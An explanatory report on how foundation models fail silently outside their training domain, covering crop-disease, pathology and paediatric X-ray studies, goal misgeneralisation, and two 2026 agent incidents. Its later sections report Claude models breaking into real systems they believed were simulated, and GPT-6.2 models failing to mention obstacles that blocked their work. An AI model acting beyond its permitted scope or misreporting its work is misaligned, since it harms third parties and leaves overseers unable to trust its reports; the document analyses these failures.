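Rules based on a product's intended use are hard to apply to a foundation model, which learns from broad data and has many uses. But broad training data might solve the technical problem. If the data already include fields as well as laboratories, and children as well as adults, a new site may not be outside the training domain. DINOv2 did hardly any better than ordinary networks on Bangladeshi rice, but larger comparisons now exist.

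### Vision-language models and crop diseases

Vision-language models learn from pictures and text together. A contrastive model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learns to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. A generative model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer.

*AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) compared both kinds with convolutional networks. Its dataset, AgriPath-LF16, has 111,307 pictures of 16 crops and 41 diseases, sorted by whether they were taken in a laboratory or in the field. The study trained and tested the models on a balanced subset of 28,482 pictures, with 65 combinations of crop and condition. The table gives the range of macro-F1 scores within each model family, on a scale of 0 to 100.

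| Models | Trained on laboratory pictures, tested on laboratory | Trained on laboratory pictures, tested on field | Trained on both, tested on field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (2) | 97–98 | 4–6 | 70–75 |
| Contrastive (2) | 95–96 | 11–14 | 73–75 |
| Generative (3) | 89–95 | 18–25 | 69–78 |

After training on laboratory pictures alone, every model did badly on field pictures, although the generative models scored about four times as high as the convolutional networks. The test probably exaggerates the failure somewhat, because the only laboratory collection of rice pictures covers four classes and one of the field collections covers ten. Several of the rice diseases in the field test were therefore probably not in the training data.

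The convolutional and generative models performed much more similarly once training included field pictures. On 12 classes with a balanced mix of laboratory and field pictures, both scored 82 in the field. On eight classes with mostly laboratory pictures, the generative model led by 77 to 72, but each class had at most 23 field pictures for testing. Broad training seems to help most where field pictures are scarce, and it replaces only a small part of what they provide. That help may not come from breadth alone, since the largest generative model is hundreds of times the size of the convolutional networks.

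CLIP can also classify leaves without any training on them (zero-shot classification). The user writes a few sentences describing each disease, and CLIP picks the disease whose description best matches the picture. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 945 field pictures of potato leaves that were healthy or had early or late blight. CLIP's macro-F1 was 66.3, compared with 33.7 for the best convolutional network trained on PlantVillage's potato pictures and 61.4 for the best transformer. The study gives no scores on laboratory pictures, so it doesn't show how much the trained networks' performance dropped in the field.

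CLIP had a higher macro-F1 than the transformer, but the transformer ranked the pictures better, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89 compared with 0.80 for CLIP. Label shift is one likely reason for the transformer's lower macro-F1. Only 7% of the training pictures showed healthy leaves, compared with 28% of the field pictures, and a network trained on the first mix will predict "healthy" too rarely on the second. CLIP did not learn from such a mix. Correcting for class frequencies might have put the transformer ahead on macro-F1 as well.

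Three classes are also an easy test. On the 65 classes of AgriPath-LF16, a larger version of CLIP scored 14.3 without training. Mooraj and colleagues' largest generative model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 66.9 without training, but only when it had to choose among four listed answers. No generative model scored above 4 when simply instructed to name the crop and disease, partly because many answers didn't match any of the dataset's classes.

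### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology foundation models learn from millions of images of stained tissue. They turn each small patch of a slide into a list of features, which a hospital can use to build its own classifier for a particular cancer. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves patterns in the images that are unrelated to disease.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches covering five cancers and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar features and calculated a robustness index:

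R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

The index counts each patch's neighbours with the same cancer and those from the same centre, sums each count over all patches, and divides the first total by the second. A single patch with 30 neighbours of the same cancer and 40 from the same centre would have a ratio of 0.75. A value below 1 means the features group patches more by centre than by cancer. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with an index of 1.2. A simple classifier using features from another model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

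As with Noyan's background pixels, this proves only that the cue is available. But de Jong and colleagues also examined what caused the errors, by classifying each patch by its nearest neighbours and checking where the misleading neighbours came from. By chance, 20% would have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by an overlapping team, found weaknesses in all 20 models it tested. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, reports that the models' features identified the hospital of origin with 88–98% accuracy. One classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that had supplied healthy tissue in training.

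Kömen and colleagues explain that more data don't automatically remove the signature, because developers train these models without labels, using methods that capture any difference between images, including differences in staining. Studies disagree about how much scale helps. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites studies in which features reflected hospital and scanner more than biology, whatever the amount of training data. This doesn't hold for every model, since Virchow2's features separate tumour from normal tissue more strongly than they separate hospitals. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the size of the training data. Larger training sets therefore seem to weaken the signature, but no model has lost it.

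The signature does most harm when it predicts the diagnosis in a hospital's own training slides. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*. They used slides from two centres to build equally sized training sets in which the link between centre and diagnosis ranged from none to complete. In the test slides, centre and diagnosis were unrelated. Across six foundation models and four datasets, accuracy fell consistently as the link grew stronger, though two models that were also trained on text held up well on one breast cancer dataset.

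Carretero and colleagues then tried ComBat, a standard correction that removes differences between centres in the features' mean and spread. It lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 set-ups. When diagnosis is correlated with centre, removing the differences between centres can remove part of the diagnostic signal. A similar problem probably explains why adaptive batch normalisation worsened performance on rice leaves.

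Other remedies look better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training against these signatures raised a later version of the robustness index in every model, by 0.048 to 0.366, with little loss of information about disease. That index measures which patches the features group together, so it is only indirect evidence of fewer wrong diagnoses. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, several foundation models performed well on new stains and scanners, and much better when training included a few slides with varied staining.

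### Chest X-rays of children

Children are a harder test than new scanners, because their anatomy differs as well as the image. *From Adults to Children* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, 2026) compared six foundation models with two ordinary convolutional networks. Each model's features were used to train a classifier on adult X-rays only, which was then tested on adults and on children. The table gives results for six of the eight models, with the features left unchanged.

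| Model | Earlier training | AUROC, adults | AUROC, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images and text | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| DINOv2 | General photographs | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| DenseNet-121 (ordinary network) | Labelled photographs | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| BioViL-T | Medical images and text | 0.81 | 0.39 |

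Every model lost more than 0.10. The best foundation models did far better on children than the ordinary networks, but breadth alone doesn't explain their lead. RAD-DINO, which had learned from chest X-rays, did much better than DINOv2, which has the same design and size. BioViL-T also had medical training, yet it ranked children worse than chance.

Adapting the whole network to adult X-rays raised the average score on children from 0.61 to 0.69, but it lowered the scores of MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP, so a developer can't assume that more adaptation is safer. Adult scores also didn't reliably predict scores on children. After full adaptation, DenseNet-121 scored 0.88 on adults and 0.66 on children, while BiomedCLIP with unchanged features scored 0.85 on adults and 0.75 on children.

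The two collections differ in labelling as well as age, which may explain part of the loss. In the adult training data, a finding counted as present if any of three radiologists reported it, whereas a single radiologist labelled each child's X-ray. The category "other diseases" probably also covers different conditions in the two collections, because the children's has 15 labels and the adults' has six.

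These tests used only the part of each model that processes images. In *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues (2026) tested a complete generative model, Google's MedGemma, which writes its findings in words. In an earlier benchmark, it had answered 84% of questions on 200 chest X-rays correctly, compared with 77% for the best radiology resident. Given an X-ray of an infant whose heart outline was greatly enlarged by fluid, it reported a normal heart and clear lungs. It found a swallowed object on an upright X-ray, but when the child was lying down and rotated, it missed the same object and added diagnoses that the image didn't support.

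Muringathuparambil and colleagues present single cases, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. The model also failed to name tuberculosis in an adult with classic signs, which suggests the patient's age doesn't explain all of its errors. Still, the incorrect reports of normal hearts and clear lungs read like correct ones.

### A training domain without a clear edge

Several of the checks described earlier depend on knowing where a model's training domain ends. This is much harder to determine for a foundation model than for a leaf classifier trained on PlantVillage, whose training domain anyone can inspect.

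Detectors such as the nearest-neighbour score need the training pictures as a reference, and users of a foundation model often can't obtain them. Even with those pictures, the detectors might not help much. A collection drawn from the whole web probably contains some newborns' X-rays, so another newborn's X-ray would have close neighbours and pass as familiar even if the model hadn't learned what is normal at that age.

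External validation is similarly difficult because users can rarely be sure that the test cases were absent from training. CLIP was trained on pictures and captions from the web, and 281 of the 945 potato pictures in Benabbas and colleagues' test also came from the web, so CLIP's training data may have included some of them. A hospital can avoid this problem by testing on its own new, unpublished cases.

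Test scores are also harder to interpret for general-purpose models than for narrow ones. A general-purpose model has no single distribution behind its score, so its average depends on the mixture of questions someone chose. Suppose a model answers 90% of textbook questions correctly and 60% of questions about farmers' photographs. It would score 84% on a benchmark with 80% textbook questions and 20% photograph questions, and 66% if those proportions were reversed. For a farmer who asks only about photographs, its accuracy would be 60%.

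Mukundan and colleagues point out that past conversations don't determine what future ones will look like, because what a user types next depends on the model's last answer, the design of the app and the user's own choices. They argue that a benchmark average can't serve as a guarantee without a justified link between the test and the intended use.

Narrowing the task makes both problems easier to manage. A clinic that uses a general model only to check adult X-rays for pneumothorax can collect a few hundred such X-rays, use them as the reference for a detector and estimate the model's accuracy for that population. The clinic is then using the general model as a narrow one, and can validate it locally like any other.

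### Goal misgeneralisation

Some general-purpose models also act as agents, which carry out a series of steps instead of giving a single answer. An agent can fail in a new setting without losing any of its skills. The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to a reward, and rewarded the agent for touching the coin.

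The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

The cause closely resembles the shortcut in the tomato photographs. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, just as dim light and blight went together in the pictures, so the agent earned the same reward whether it pursued the coin or the end of the level. It would also pass a test on new levels built the same way, because the coin would still be at the end. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made the error much rarer, just as varied backgrounds make a leaf classifier less dependent on the background.

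A leaf classifier and an agent can make similar mistakes, but they differ in what happens next. The classifier produces a label, and a person decides whether to spray. An agent takes hundreds of actions, adjusting each to the result of the last, so it can get past obstacles that might have stopped a less capable system. Better lesion detection would make the classifier safer, but better jumping would only help an agent heading for the wrong place get there more reliably.

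Saying that the agent has a "goal" also assumes more than the comparison with classifiers needs. The agent ran past the coin, which shows that the coin didn't control its behaviour, but it could have had either a goal of reaching the end of the level or a simple habit of moving right. The difference hardly matters for predicting the failure in CoinRun. It would matter for an agent with many more options, because a habit stops working when the path is blocked, while an agent with a goal may look for another way.

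### Two observations of agents in 2026

Recent reports raise the question of whether far more capable agents fail in the same way. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which Claude models were supposed to attack simulated computer systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real.

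This is arguably the same failure. The setting changed, and the models stayed competent but kept behaving in ways that would have been acceptable in a simulation. If claims such as "this is a simulation" were nearly always true in training, a model could have learned to rely on them and largely ignore other evidence, much as the CoinRun agent relied on position.

The argument against treating this as the same failure is that the testers supplied the false information, which no one did to the leaf classifier. The models also had evidence of the change in front of them, whereas a classifier that has learned only brightness has nothing to weigh against it. And the models remained accurate at the task, since the break-ins succeeded, but they misjudged whether to continue. To distinguish a learned shortcut from general recklessness, researchers would need to run an experiment like moving the coin,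 in which they varied the statement and the other signs separately to see which one changed the behaviour.

OpenAI describes a different problem in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. To the user, this can look exactly like silent failure, because the report seems complete even though something went wrong.

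However, OpenAI compared new models with an older one on the same tests, so the result gives no evidence that an unfamiliar setting caused the omissions. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, whereas no instruction can make a softmax classifier report a leaf disease missing from its list. The omissions were silent, like the earlier failures, and the break-ins had some features of a shift, but neither report establishes the full pattern of silent failure outside a model's training domain.

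### Asking the model

One advantage of general-purpose models is that they respond to instructions. A user can ask one to explain its answer, look up a fact or say when it doesn't know. Looking things up could correct some errors that a narrow model can't. For example, a system that measures a newborn's cardiothoracic ratio as 55% could find the normal range for that age and avoid wrongly reporting disease. This would help less if the model had misread the image.

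A model's explanations are a weaker check on its answers than they appear. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five openly available models on 6,048 questions about chest X-rays. Pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) was the subject of 864 questions, and half of those X-rays showed one. Two models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" all 864 times. They never hedged or declined to answer, and their fluent explanations named the signs of pneumothorax and said they were absent. MedGemma detected pneumothorax in 38% of the 432 X-rays that showed it, and Lingshu in 67%.

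An average over all the findings can easily hide this. Pneumothorax accounted for one question in seven, so a model that was right 80% of the time on everything else would still score 76% overall.

The two failing models had picked up information about the disease that didn't reach their answers. When Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on the models' internal features, it could recover which X-rays showed a pneumothorax. AgriPath reports a similar result for leaves. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on multiple-choice questions rose from 66.9 to 89.9 after Mooraj and colleagues trained only its language part. Training on local labels may therefore repair such a model more easily than it would repair a narrow one that never learned the right features. But a user who relies on the model's written explanation can't tell that it needs repair.

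CLIP's explanations are also limited because it selects them from sentences that researchers have prepared. When it classified one potato leaf with early blight as healthy, the closest of the 18 sentences described a "vibrant, intact potato plant". Benabbas and colleagues suggest that a farmer could read this, look at the plant and spot the mistake. That could work when the symptoms are obvious, but the description adds little to the label "healthy", so it doesn't help a farmer who can't recognise early blight.

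Mooraj and colleagues found that generative models sometimes gave no usable diagnosis. Some answers named crops that weren't in the collection, such as "icelandic raspberry", and about 40% of the unusable answers were blank. They call the blanks silent failures, but in the sense used here they are closer to the opposite, because a farmer can see that the app has returned nothing. After training on laboratory pictures alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a usable answer every time, but its macro-F1 in the field was 24.6, so a blank would often have been better.

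Being able to ask questions doesn't guarantee better answers, either. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some users left out important information or didn't follow good advice. In a separate study of four public chatbots, physicians judged 5% to 13% of the answers to patients' questions unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The questions were chosen to probe safety, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary users get bad advice.

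The X-ray and leaf studies mostly tested models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. These models' failure to express doubt is strong evidence about models that a clinic might run on its own computers, but weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. OpenAI's finding on unmentioned obstacles suggests that newer models may not always report their difficulties.

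A site can measure this directly by giving the model local cases with known answers, including some it has no good basis for answering, such as an image too blurred to read, and allowing "I don't know" as a reply. If the model declines 30 of 40 unanswerable cases but also 100 of 200 that it would have got right, it avoids most of the answers it should not give but also withholds half of the correct ones. If it declines none of the 40, users can't treat its willingness to answer as a sign that the answer is correct.
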